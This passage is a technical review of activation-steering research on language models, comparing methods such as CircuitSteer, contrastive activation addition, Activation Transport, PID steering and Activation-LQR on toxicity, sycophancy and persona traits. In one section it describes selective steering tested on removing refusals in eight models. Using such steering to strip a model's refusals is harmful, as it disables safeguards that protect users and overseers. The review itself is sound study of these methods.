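CircuitSteer's results might come simply from the number of layers it steers. To test this, Saadatinia and colleagues applied ordinary difference-in-means vectors (Contrastive Activation Addition, or CAA) at the same layers with the same coefficient. Each cell gives the reduction in toxicity, followed by perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

| Steered layers | Gemma, CircuitSteer | Gemma, CAA | Llama, CircuitSteer | Llama, CAA |
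|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 / 0.75 | 0.101 / 1.31 | 0.082 / 0.06 | 0.100 / 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.055 / 0.84 | 0.101 / 2.67 | 0.087 / 0.07 | 0.100 / 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.071 / 0.97 | 0.101 / 3.83 | 0.095 / 0.08 | 0.100 / 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.086 / 0.92 | 0.101 / 6.37 | 0.099 / 0.10 | 0.100 / 0.72 |

In Gemma, adding layers to CAA ruined the text without reducing toxicity any further, and Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that extra layers help only when their directions align. These figures don't clearly support that conclusion. With one layer, CAA already reduced toxicity by more than CircuitSteer did with four. The reduction then stayed at 0.101 as layers were added, which suggests that the first layer had removed nearly all the toxicity and left nothing for further layers to reduce. In Llama, CAA never raised perplexity above the unsteered level. CircuitSteer's perplexity there was a tenth of the unsteered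 level or less, which may mean that its text was repetitive or that a few extreme values inflated the unsteered baseline.

Equal coefficients can also change the activations by different amounts, because steering vectors can differ in length. If the dictionary directions have length 1, as is usual, their average cannot be longer than 1, and the average of eight directions at right angles has a length of about 0.35. A difference in means is not rescaled, so it may be many times longer. Saadatinia and colleagues do not report the lengths of their vectors.

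A second control used seven whole-number coefficients, from −4 to 2, in Gemma. CAA at CircuitSteer's layers reduced toxicity by 0.232, about twice CircuitSteer's 0.113, but only two of the seven coefficients (one of them presumably zero) kept perplexity within the limit. On sycophancy, only a coefficient of zero did. The CAA vectors may have been too long for these coefficients, which would explain both results, and a value such as −0.2 might have worked. The controls therefore show that ordinary vectors at full strength in four layers wreck Gemma's text, but not that weaker ones would.

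### Removing parts of the method

The ablations change one part of CircuitSteer at a time and keep the coefficient fixed. The table gives the reduction in the unwanted behaviour, with a dash where perplexity fell outside the permitted range.

| Version | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
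| No alignment requirement | – | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Opposed directions only | – | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Random features | – | 0.062 | – | – |
| One layer | – | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |

Only the first column supports Saadatinia and colleagues' claim that every ingredient is necessary. On toxicity in Gemma, the method did slightly better without the alignment requirement, and random features achieved four fifths of the full effect. Toxicity reductions vary so much between prompts (a standard deviation of about 0.20) that with 50 prompts, gaps of a few hundredths are weak evidence of a real difference.

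The sycophancy scores are much more precise, and they show that steering one layer of Llama worked clearly better than the full method. It reduced sycophancy more, with a perplexity of 1.04 times normal instead of 1.49. The paper's text nevertheless describes the full method as the only version to combine a meaningful reduction with fluency on that task. The best evidence that direction matters is that the version with opposed directions was weaker than the full method in every column.

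Saadatinia and colleagues also tested refusals in Llama, where CircuitSteer had a large effect and CAA at a single layer had almost none. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the number of layers, because they computed CircuitSteer's vectors at the first token of the model's answer and CAA's from the prompt. CircuitSteer also raised median perplexity from 13.4 to 35.7, well above the 1.5-fold increase allowed in the main trial.

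### Steering every layer

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, derive steering vectors from fine-tuning. They train a small set of weight changes, called an adapter, that gives a model a habit such as writing in bullet points. They calculate how each layer's activation would change per unit of adapter strength, and average this over many prompts to get a fixed vector for each layer. They tested three habits (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language), singly and in combination, and used trained classifiers to check whether each requested habit appeared.

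| Model | One layer | All layers | Effective number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 7.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 20.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 35.4% | 11.1 |

All three habits became more frequent in Qwen. Gemma's gain is smaller than the uncertainty in its individual scores. In Mistral, analogies fell from 16.6% to 0.3%, which accounts for about three quarters of the decline in the average.

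The last column gives the effective number of layers, which measures how evenly the push was spread. It is one divided by the sum of p² over all layers, where p is a layer's share of the total squared length of the vectors. Ten equal pushes give 10, while a split of 90% and 10% between two layers gives 1.2. The column does not predict which models benefit, since Mistral's value lies between those of the two models that improved. It also does not measure total strength, which varied too because the all-layer vectors came from adapters trained at every layer.

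Mistral can produce these habits. When Kunda and colleagues applied the adapters as weight changes, adherence was 78.9%, more than twice what the all-layer vectors achieved. Converting the adapters to vectors involves averaging over prompts, which removes the adapter's dependence on the current activation, and a linear approximation, which ignores interactions between changes at different layers. The error from the approximation grows with the square of the steering strength. Either the averaging or the approximation could explain the poor result in Mistral. Kunda and colleagues say that all-layer steering does not degrade output, but the classifiers measured only the habits, so the scores are not evidence for this claim.

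### Two traits at different layers

Spreading vectors over layers looks more harmful in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, where Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered two writing traits at once. They tuned a layer and a coefficient for each trait separately, then compared several ways of combining the vectors. Language models scored trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100.

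| How the two vectors were combined | Qwen: traits | Qwen: coherence | Llama: traits | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different layers, full strength | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Same layer, full strength, overlap removed | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Same layer, average of the scaled vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Layer 16, average of unit vectors | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
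| Layer 20, average of unit vectors | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors at different layers amplify each other's effects, whereas vectors at a single layer can balance. A simpler explanation is that the steering strengths differ. In the last two rows, the coefficient is twice the average length of a steering vector at that layer, so after averaging, each of the two traits gets a push about as long as one ordinary vector, equivalent to a coefficient of about 1. The tuned coefficients in the first row came from a search that started with values from 1 to 5.

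The second row also suggests that the separation in depth is not the main problem. Adding both vectors at full strength in one layer gave slightly less coherent text in Qwen, and somewhat more coherent text in Llama, than adding them in different layers. If the separation were the main problem, using one layer should have helped in both models. The comparison is imperfect, because the second and third methods fall back on different layers whenever the two traits have different tuned layers. In Qwen, the traits were also stronger with the weaker push at layer 20 than with the full-strength push.

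The unit-vector average also weakens with each added trait, because each vector's share of a fixed coefficient shrinks. This would explain why coherence rose and trait expression fell when Subbiah and colleagues went from two traits to four.

### Double counting and sequential estimation

Steering vectors computed from an unsteered model can be wrong for a steered one, even if their lengths are sensible. Suppose that, along some direction, harmless texts average 0 and toxic texts average −4 at the first steered layer. The layer in between lowers the toxic average by another 2, so without steering it is −6 at the second steered layer.

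| Method | First push | Second push | Toxic average after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Vectors computed separately | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Vectors computed sequentially | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The second vector, computed separately, is meant to close a gap of 6, but the first vector has already closed 4 of it. Activation Transport, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, avoids this by estimating each layer's intervention with the earlier ones already applied. In the version Nguyen and colleagues describe, only the toxic examples receive the first push, so they reach the second layer at −2 and the new difference in means is 2.

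Nguyen and colleagues tested Mean-AcT, the version of Activation Transport that shifts activations by a constant, with vectors computed both ways. They averaged the figures over ten runs and measured perplexity on Wikipedia sentences.

| Measure | Unsteered | Separate | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 4.17% | 1.12% | 0.68% |
| Gemma-2-2B, perplexity | 13.98 | 14.53 | 14.92 |
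| Llama-3-8B, toxicity | 5.80% | 1.78% | 1.21% |
| Llama-3-8B, perplexity | 9.06 | 9.36 | 9.83 |

Sequential estimation cut the remaining toxicity by 39% in Gemma and 32% in Llama. Toxicity scores from a language model also fell in both, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

Removing the double-counted part should weaken the total push, yet toxicity fell further and perplexity rose more, as if the steering had become stronger. Double counting alone therefore does not explain the pattern. One possible reason is how the steering strength was tuned. Rodríguez and colleagues accepted any strength that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than one point, and all four steered results meet that condition. If Nguyen and colleagues tuned the same way, smaller sequential vectors would have left room for a larger coefficient. The sequential vectors may also have pointed in a better direction, since they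 are computed from what is still wrong after the earlier layers have reacted to the steering.

Linear-AcT gained much less from sequential estimation. Its toxicity rose from 0.95% to 1.00% in Gemma and fell from 1.87% to 1.68% in Llama, both within the spread across runs. Linear-AcT's push already depends on the activation, so it can shrink when an earlier layer has made part of the change, which may leave less for sequential estimation to correct.

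### Training later vectors on steered activations

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, apply the sequential idea to different traits at different layers. For each trait, they train a linear classifier to tell high examples from low ones and use its direction as the steering vector. They train the first classifier on ordinary activations, and each later one on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations already steered by the earlier vectors at random strengths, so that its vector still works when a user changes the earlier settings.

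Their main comparison aimed to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Version | Perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Vectors trained separately | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Vectors trained sequentially | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |
| Random layers | 14.79 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

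The separately trained vectors did more damage and had less effect, so excess strength along the right directions cannot fully explain the harm. This is the clearest case here of harm from ignoring earlier steering, although the comparison tested only one combination of traits. Sequential training also made the vectors overlap less. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5 add up to a length of 1.73 if both have the same sign and only 1 if one is reversed, so overlapping vectors can overdo one change and cancel another even in layers that pass everything on unchanged. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of this overlap from the effect of steering on later activations.

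### Choosing which layers to steer

The last row of that table shows the effect of poor placement. Steering at random layers gave about the same perplexity as the full method, but it hardly changed the traits, and extraversion moved in the wrong direction. Hoppe and colleagues normally choose the layer with the highest Fisher ratio. This is the squared distance between the two groups' averages along the vector, divided by the sum of their variances, so it favours layers where the groups are far apart and tightly clustered.

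Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use a simpler rule. They take one direction for the whole model and steer only the layers where the two groups' averages along it have opposite signs. A layer with averages of 3 and −2 qualifies, but one with 5 and 1 does not. The rule therefore depends on where zero lies as well as on how far apart the groups are. The layers that qualify tend to be in the middle of the network or later.

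Selective steering, which rotates activations within a plane only at the layers the rule picks, was tested on removing refusals in eight models. Perplexity stayed below the set limit at every angle in every model, whereas rotating all layers often pushed it above the limit, especially in small models. On a short test of arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-3B solved 88% both without steering and with selective steering, but 0% and 85% with the two established methods of rotating all layers. Gemma-2-2B solved 70% without steering, 69% with selective steering, and 0% and 8% with the two all-layer methods. By the main judge's scoring, selective steering changed the target behaviour at least as often as the all-layer methods in all eight models.

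Dang and Ngo changed both the rotation formula and the choice of layers. They attribute part of the benefit to preserving the activation's length, which they argue the older formula doesn't do. But as printed, both formulas preserve it. If the activation's component in the plane is (3, 4), with length 5, the older formula at 90 degrees replaces it with (0, 5), and the new one turns it to (−4, 3). The older formula sends every activation to the same angle, while the new one turns each activation by the same amount and so keeps the differences in angle between prompts. Dang and Ngo report that undoing either change made the results much worse, which suggests that the choice of layers matters by itself. Steering fewer layers also reduces the total amount of steering, so the fairest comparison would be with an equal number of layers picked at random.

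### How far stacking helps and why it does damage

These trials score text, so none can show compounding in the strict sense, where the deviation is larger than the sum of the pushes. The wanted effect grew more slowly than the number of pushes. From one layer to four, CircuitSteer's reduction in toxicity roughly doubled in Gemma and rose by a fifth in Llama. CAA's reduction did not grow at all, probably because there was no toxicity left to remove. The damage grew faster in Gemma, where the logarithm of CAA's relative perplexity rose about sevenfold from one layer to four. A single push four times as large might have done as much harm, so this increase isn't evidence that later layers amplified the earlier pushes.

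A test by Saadatinia and colleagues on Qwen3.5-27B is a better sign that spreading a push over several layers can help. CAA reduced toxicity by 0.241 when applied at several layers with a coefficient of −1, and by 0.197 when applied at one layer with a coefficient of −3. If the multi-layer version steered three layers, as in the main trial, its coefficients also add up to −3. The vectors may still have differed in length, and the comparison doesn't include perplexity for either version.

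Too much total strength is the best-supported cause of damage. It accounts for most of the incoherence when Subbiah and colleagues combined traits, and could account for all of CAA's collapse in Gemma. The next best-supported cause is probably ignoring how changes at one layer propagate to later layers. The evidence for this comes mainly from the personality vectors, since for Mean-AcT sequential estimation improved the effect without reducing the damage. Opposed directions clearly weaken steering, but requiring directions to agree was essential in only one of CircuitSteer's four ablation tests.

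## PID steering: a feedback law computed in advance

Sequential estimation computes each layer's steering vector from the gap that remains after steering earlier layers. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, by Nguyen and colleagues, treats this gap as a control error and corrects it with a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a type widely used in industry. The paper supports the method with stability proofs, plots of the gap across layers and a toxicity trial. The proofs and plots describe an average over training prompts, so they don't show how the method affects an individual prompt. The trial scores only text and therefore can't confirm that the average behaved as the proofs predict.

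### The control law

Let r(k) be the difference in means at layer k, wanted examples minus unwanted ones. The steering vector is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

The proportional term, with gain K_p, pushes in proportion to the current gap. The integral term adds up the gaps at all earlier layers, so it keeps pushing as long as a gap persists, even a small one. The derivative term responds to the change in the gap since the previous layer. When the gap is closing quickly, this term weakens the push, which is meant to prevent overshoot.

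Suppose the activation is a single number, the gap starts at 4, and every layer passes the remaining gap on unchanged and then widens it by 1:

r(k+1) = r(k) − u(k) + 1

With K_p = 1, K_i = 0.2 and K_d = 0.1, only the proportional term acts at the first layer. It pushes by 4, which closes the gap, but the layer then opens a new gap of 1. At the next layer, the earlier gaps sum to 4 and the gap has fallen by 3, so u(1) = 1 + 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. The layer again adds 1, which leaves a gap of 0.5. The earlier gaps now sum to 5 and the gap has fallen by 0.5, so u(2) = 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.45, and after the layer adds 1 the gap is 0.05.

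| Layer | P only: gap, push | P and I: gap, push | P, I and D: gap, push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1.8 | 1, 1.5 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0.2, 1.2 | 0.5, 1.45 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.04 | 0.05, 1.105 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.04 | −0.055 |

With the proportional term alone, the gap stays at 1 no matter how many layers follow, which is the steady-state error described earlier. The integral term can supply the push of 1 that every layer requires even when the current gap is zero, because an accumulated gap of 5, multiplied by 0.2, gives 1.

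### Ordinary steering as proportional control

If K_i and K_d are zero, the law reduces to a difference in means times a coefficient. Nguyen and colleagues therefore classify ActAdd, directional ablation and Mean-AcT as proportional controllers and conclude that all three leave a steady-state error.

Their derivation pairs each unwanted prompt with a wanted one and linearises each layer around the wanted prompt's activation. Averaging over the pairs gives

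r(k+1) = Ā_k [r(k) − u(k)] + w(k)

where Ā_k is the average Jacobian and w(k) is a disturbance. For a single number and a constant factor a, proportional control settles at a gap of w / (1 − a(1 − K_p)), which is zero only if w is zero.

The disturbance w(k) comes mostly from differences between prompts, though it also includes whatever the linear approximation misses. Suppose two pairs have gaps of 2 and 4, and the layer multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 1.5. A push of 3 closes the average gap but leaves individual gaps of −1 and 1. The layer turns these into −0.5 and 1.5, so the average gap grows from 0 to 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues treat w(k) as external, but each push changes how far apart the individual gaps are, and that spread helps determine the next disturbance.

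The classification suits Mean-AcT, whose vectors come from examples that the earlier steering has already moved. It suits ActAdd much less well, because ActAdd's vectors come from the unsteered model. Pushes don't change its r(k), and the recursion above doesn't describe how its vectors arise. Adding an integral term to such vectors would make the problem worse. In the worked example, the unsteered gaps are 4, 5 and 6, so a proportional-integral controller would push by 4, 5.8 and 7.8, even though the first push had already closed most of the gap. The stability results apply only to the sequential version of the law.

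### Disturbances the integral term can cancel

Nguyen and colleagues give a condition for adding the integral term safely. Let M be a limit on how much any Ā_k can stretch a vector, and q the corresponding limit for Ā_k(1 − K_p). The condition is

q + M K_i < 1

In the worked example q is 0 and M is 1, so any positive K_i below 1 satisfies the condition. When the condition holds, the proposition guarantees that bounded disturbances cause only bounded gaps and that the integral term cancels the *matched* part of the disturbance. A disturbance is matched if some push before the layer could have produced it. Suppose a layer passes on the first entry of an activation and erases the second. Only corrections to the first entry get through, so a disturbance of (1, 2) leaves an error of (0, 2) that no controller acting before that layer can remove.

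Complete erasure is probably rare, because a layer's Jacobian is the identity plus a reaction, and the reaction would have to cancel the identity exactly along some direction. Near-erasure is a more realistic problem. If a layer shrinks a direction by a factor of 100, cancelling a disturbance along it takes a push 100 times as large as the disturbance.

The integral term also needs time to build up across layers. It cancels a matched disturbance fully only if the disturbance and the Jacobian stop changing from layer to layer, as the paper's appendix states. If the disturbance reverses at every layer, the accumulated gap is a poor predictor of the disturbance at the next layer.

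The proof has a more basic problem, which is a sign error in the equation for how its upper limits on the current gap and the accumulated gap grow. With the sign corrected, the limits grow indefinitely for any positive K_i, so the proof does not show whether the loop is stable. The theorem for the full PID law says that a small enough derivative gain preserves stability, but it assumes a stable proportional-integral loop, which this proof does not establish.

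The condition is correct when the gap is a single number, every layer multiplies it by the same positive factor, and K_p is at most 1. It can fail in other cases because M measures how much a layer stretches a push but not the direction of the result. For example, if the factor is −1, K_p is 1 and K_i is 0.2, then q + M K_i is 0.2, but each layer reverses the correction and the gap eventually grows by 17% per layer. Nguyen and colleagues report that layers pass on the direction of the initial gap without reversing it, which rules out this failure along that one direction.

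The paper's figures for real models show that its condition is only loosely related to actual stability. For K_p = 1, the stable range given for K_i in Gemma-2-2B is −0.1355 to 0.1355. The negative values cannot be right in the one-number model, since a negative integral gain adds to the error it is supposed to remove. The range also implies that M is about 7.4. By the paper's formula, proportional steering is then guaranteed stable only for K_p between 0.86 and 1.14, which excludes steering at half strength. The assumption of bounded Jacobians is safe, since M is certainly finite in a network with a few dozen layers, but a bound of 7.4 is too large for the guarantee to be much use at the strengths people use.

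### Overshoot

An integral controller tends to overshoot because the accumulated gap can shrink only after the current gap has changed sign. Nguyen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the first overshoot that rises with the integral gain K_i, so the gain that closes the gap fastest also permits a large overshoot. They also state that adding the derivative term never increases the first overshoot.

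The derivative term does not always reduce overshoot. In the worked example, it reduces the largest overshoot from 0.80 to 0.76 when there is no disturbance. With the disturbance of 1, it raises the overshoot from 0.04 to 0.10, even though K_d = 0.1 is within the paper's limit. The derivative term weakens the push early on, so the integral term accumulates a larger gap and later causes more overshoot. The proof doesn't account for this because it assumes that the controllers with and without the derivative term reach the overshoot with the same current and accumulated gaps.

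### Average gaps and finite depth

Bringing the average gap to zero can leave the individual gaps open. In the example with two pairs, the gaps after the layer were −0.5 and 1.5. A further push of 0.5 brings their average to zero but leaves them at −1 and 1. The paper's appendix argues that the error from linearising stays bounded because the controller removes most of the average gap, leaving mainly differences between individual prompts. But the controller does not regulate those differences, and the appendix does not show that they stay small.

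To show how the gap settles, Nguyen and colleagues steered a randomly initialised Llama 3 model with 150 layers and the trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. At each layer they plotted the product of the current average gap and the initial one. Under proportional control, this product levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large dip below zero, and adding the derivative term made the dip smaller.

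The random model is weak evidence about language models. Its layers are untrained and statistically alike, which makes a steady state far more likely, and it is four to six times as deep as the trained models in the paper's smaller experiments. Qwen is a better test, but the plot shows only the part of the gap that still lies along the gap's initial direction. This part is somewhat informative, because the paper cites earlier work in which unsteered gaps at different layers always had positive cosines. Still, directions for a property can rotate substantially with depth, and a gap that had become orthogonal to its initial direction would look closed on this plot.

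Depth matters because a small integral gain closes the gap slowly. In the worked example, with K_i = 0.05 and no derivative term, the gap would still be 0.22 after 26 layers, the depth of Gemma-2-2B. Under proportional control, it would be 1.

In *Closing the Loop*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) applied the same layer-by-layer law to a transformer that writes orchestral scores and has only 12 sublayers. The integral term removed the proportional controller's residual error within those sublayers, and PID did 17–47% less damage to musical quality than proportional control, by a measure that combines pitch variety, scale and rhythm. Prokopiou and colleagues say that a shallow network needs a higher K_i because the integral sum has fewer steps to build up. Steering pitch did need a higher K_i, 0.2, but steering note duration needed only 0.025, less than the values that worked in Gemma,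 so depth cannot be the only thing that determines the gain.

### The toxicity trial

For their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues put the PID law into Mean-AcT, called the result PID-AcT, and followed the set-up of Rodríguez and colleagues. The reported results are averages over ten runs.

| Measure | Unsteered | Sequential Mean-AcT | PID-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity (classifier) | 4.17 ± 0.32% | 0.68 ± 0.21% | 0.51 ± 0.21% |
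| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity (Llama judge) | 13.42 ± 1.08% | 3.23 ± 0.44% | 2.90 ± 0.55% |
| Gemma-2-2B, perplexity on Wikipedia | 13.98 | 14.92 ± 0.25 | 15.22 ± 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MMLU | 53.1% | 51.8 ± 0.6% | 51.3 ± 0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, toxicity (classifier) | 5.80% | 1.21 ± 0.41% | 0.72 ± 0.49% |
| Llama-3-8B, toxicity (Llama judge) | 15.00% | 5.09 ± 0.64% | 4.36 ± 0.81% |
| Llama-3-8B, perplexity on Wikipedia | 9.06 | 9.83 ± 0.21 | 9.56 ± 0.20 |
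| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 65.3% | 64.2 ± 0.4% | 64.5 ± 0.4% |

PID-AcT cut toxicity about eightfold in both models, while sequential Mean-AcT cut it sixfold in Gemma and nearly fivefold in Llama. The integral and derivative terms can account only for the difference between the two methods. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the ten runs, that difference, as measured by the classifier, is 1.8 standard errors in Gemma and 2.4 in Llama. A third judge, the model QVQ-72B, also rated PID-AcT's outputs less toxic than Mean-AcT's for both Gemma and Llama.

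The Gemma result is hard to attribute to PID. Rodríguez and colleagues had already measured sequential Mean-AcT at 0.54 ± 0.44% in that model, nearly the same as PID-AcT's 0.51%, with a Wikipedia perplexity of only 14.21. PID-AcT raised perplexity by 1.24 points, which would have disqualified it under their one-point limit. Their trial and the later one have identical figures for the unsteered model and several baselines, so those rows were probably copied, but the Mean-AcT row was evidently measured again.

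The evidence for PID-AcT is stronger in Llama. Its 0.72% is better than both the 1.38 ± 0.17% that Rodríguez and colleagues reported for sequential Mean-AcT and the result of the newer Mean-AcT run. PID-AcT also had slightly lower Wikipedia perplexity and slightly higher MMLU accuracy than that newer run. The perplexity of the generated text rose from 5.71 to 6.08, but the spread across runs was about as large as the rise. A later retest by Skifstad and colleagues found no clear advantage for PID-AcT over Mean-AcT in either model.

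Even the Llama improvement might come from stronger steering. Over the first four layers of the worked example, the PID pushes total 8.1 and the proportional pushes total 7. PID also has three gains to tune, while Mean-AcT has one. A comparison with a proportional controller, tuned as thoroughly and turned up until it raises perplexity by the same amount, would settle this.

### Choosing the gains

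In a sweep over all three gains on Gemma-2-2B, toxicity fell sharply as K_i rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off. Higher K_i sometimes made the results worse, particularly when K_p was 0, but a small derivative gain reversed much of this. A second sweep, on Gemma-2-9B and a different task, showed the same pattern, with the largest improvements for K_i between 0.05 and 0.10.

An integral controller would be expected to behave this way, and this is the best evidence in the paper that the separate terms play roughly the roles they are named for. Nguyen and colleagues also attribute the pattern to error dynamics that do not depend on the architecture, but two models from the same family are weak evidence for that. The sweeps also scored outputs, which can get worse when a model is steered too strongly, even without any oscillation across its layers. With K_p = 0 and M = 7.4, the stability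 condition fails by a wide margin, yet some of those settings worked once the derivative term was on, which fits poorly with the theory.

### Is it closed-loop?

Nguyen and colleagues call PID steering closed-loop, while Skifstad and colleagues call it effectively open-loop because the experimenter computes its vectors offline. The two groups are describing different stages of the same method.

PID steering uses feedback while the experimenter computes the vectors. Each push changes the average activation of the unwanted examples, which changes the gap at the next layer, and the next push is computed from that gap. ActAdd uses no feedback at any stage. Once the vectors are stored, however, PID steering adds the same ones to every prompt. This is like letting a cruise controller drive a test car along a route, recording the throttle setting at each point, and replaying the recording in every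 other car.

In the worked example, the proportional-integral controller produced pushes of 4, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.04 for the training average. The table gives the gap after four layers when these recorded pushes are replayed on other prompts, and when the same controller instead measures each prompt's own gap as it runs.

| Prompt | Recorded pushes | Live measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the training average | −0.04 | −0.04 |
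| Initial gap of 6 instead of 4 | 1.96 | −0.36 |
| Each layer widens the gap by 2 instead of 1 | 3.96 | 0.56 |

With recorded pushes, the second prompt keeps its extra gap of 2 through every layer, and the third falls behind by another 1 at each layer. None of the three gains can change this, because the pushes are calculated from the training average, without using a prompt's deviation from it. The method is therefore closed-loop only for the training average, and steering remains open-loop for the prompt being answered. To a first approximation, the layers' Jacobians determine whether the prompt's deviation grows or shrinks, as they would with any other fixed vectors.

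Prokopiou and colleagues make the same distinction. They don't call the layer-by-layer law they took from Nguyen and colleagues "closed-loop". They use the term for a second controller, which measures the music model's activations at one layer after each generated event and adjusts the steering strength for the next. Storing the vectors has practical advantages, because steering then needs no measurements while the model runs and an unusual activation cannot distort the correction.

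## Controllers that read the activation as the model runs

Live controllers compute each push from the activation they measure during the run. Activation-LQR, which Skifstad and colleagues introduced in April 2026, is the most fully tested live controller that works across layers. Most trials of live controllers compare complete methods, which differ in their targets, directions and tuning as well as in whether they measure anything. Such trials can show that a controller works, but they are weak evidence that live measurement is the reason.

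### The setpoint

Activation-LQR needs a target feature strength at every layer. As before, the strength is the projection v_k·h_k, where v_k is the direction of the difference in means at layer k. (Skifstad and colleagues write z_k for the activation.) If μ_k is the length of that difference, the setpoint is λμ_k, where λ is one number that the experimenter chooses for all layers, and the error is

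α_k = λμ_k − v_k·h_k

Multiplying by μ_k raises the target in layers where activations are longer and the two groups lie further apart.

This setpoint is measured from zero, not from the average of either group. In the toy example of polite and rude prompts, the averages have strengths of 0.8 and −4.2, so μ is 5. With λ = 1, the target is 5, far beyond the polite average. Setting the target at that average requires λ = 0.16. The same λ can therefore be mild for one concept and extreme for another. When Skifstad and colleagues steered stories towards football and churches at once with λ = 1, football appeared in 61% of the stories and churches in 18%.

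### Planning the pushes backwards

The simplest live controller would add α_k v_k at each layer, which is the shortest push that closes the gap there. Activation-LQR instead plans ahead, using a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller from 1960. The experimenter averages the activations of the wanted examples at each layer and computes the layer's Jacobian A_k at that average. If δ_k is the deviation from the target activation, then approximately

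δ_{k+1} = A_k δ_k + u_k

The regulator chooses the pushes that minimise a total cost:

sum over layers of (δ_kᵀ Q δ_k + u_kᵀ R u_k) + δ_Nᵀ Q_N δ_N

Q sets the penalty for missing the target, R sets the penalty for the size of the intervention, and Q_N sets the penalty for error at the output. Steering is stronger when Q is large and gentler when R is large.

The solution starts at the last layer and works backwards. Let S_k be the matrix for which δ_kᵀ S_k δ_k is the lowest possible cost from layer k onwards. At the output S_N = Q_N, and for each earlier layer

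K_k = (S_{k+1} + R)⁻¹ S_{k+1} A_k

S_k = Q + A_kᵀ [S_{k+1} − S_{k+1} (S_{k+1} + R)⁻¹ S_{k+1}] A_k

K_k is the gain matrix. Suppose the activation is one number, every layer passes deviations on unchanged, and all three penalty weights are 1. The last gain is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and S becomes 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The gain before it is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and the one before that is 0.62. Early gains are larger because an early correction reduces the deviation at more layers.

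The gain also depends on how the layer itself changes deviations. If the last layer halves them, its gain drops from 0.5 to 0.25, because the layer already removes part of the deviation. When the activation is a single number and a is positive, this dependence also prevents overshoot, because the controlled multiplier a − K always lies between 0 and a.

Leaving part of the correction to the layer makes sense only if the layer moves the activation towards the target. In the earlier one-number model, a layer with a factor of 0.8 pulls the strength towards 0, its value without steering, and so away from a target of 5. With both penalty weights set to 1, the regulator's gain settles at 0.46 and the strength at 3.5. Activation-LQR has no integral term, so it does not remove this steady-state error. An experimenter can compensate by raising λ, but that is a form of tuning in advance.

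### One live measurement per layer

The full control law is

u_k = (λμ_k − v_k·h_k) K_k v_k

Skifstad and colleagues apply it to the last token at every layer, and again for each new token. Only the bracket depends on the prompt. The controller reduces the 2,304 entries of a Gemma-2-2B activation to one number. The direction K_k v_k is fixed in advance, so the prompt determines only the size and sign of the push along it.

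As in the toy example, let v = (0.6, −0.8) and the target strength be 0.8. Suppose the last layer adds half of the second entry to the first, and both penalty weights are 1. The layer's Jacobian then maps v to (0.2, −0.8). The gain matrix K is half the Jacobian, so K v = (0.1, −0.4).

| Activation | Strength | Error | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | −2.8 | 3.6 | (0.36, −1.44) |
| (−2, 2) | −2.8 | 3.6 | (0.36, −1.44) |
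| (0, 8) | −6.4 | 7.2 | (0.72, −2.88) |
| (6, 1) | 2.8 | −2.0 | (−0.20, 0.80) |

The controller gives the first two activations the same push because they have the same strength, though they are otherwise quite different. The last is already more polite than the target, so the controller makes it less polite, whereas a cap would leave it unchanged.

The controller measures the strength before the layer and adds the push after it. By then the layer has turned an error along v into one along (0.2, −0.8), so the push has to oppose the error along that direction instead of along v. Activation-LQR therefore accounts for how directions rotate with depth, which a controller using only v_k would not.

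Skifstad and colleagues store the whole gain matrices, which take about 2 GB for Llama-3-8B, and report that generation slows from 47 to 34 tokens per second. Most of this memory use and slowdown looks avoidable. The control law uses K_k only in the product K_k v_k, so it would be enough to store those vectors, which would take about half a megabyte across all layers. Each layer would then need one projection and one vector addition, which should run almost as fast as ActAdd.

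### Reusing the gains for every prompt

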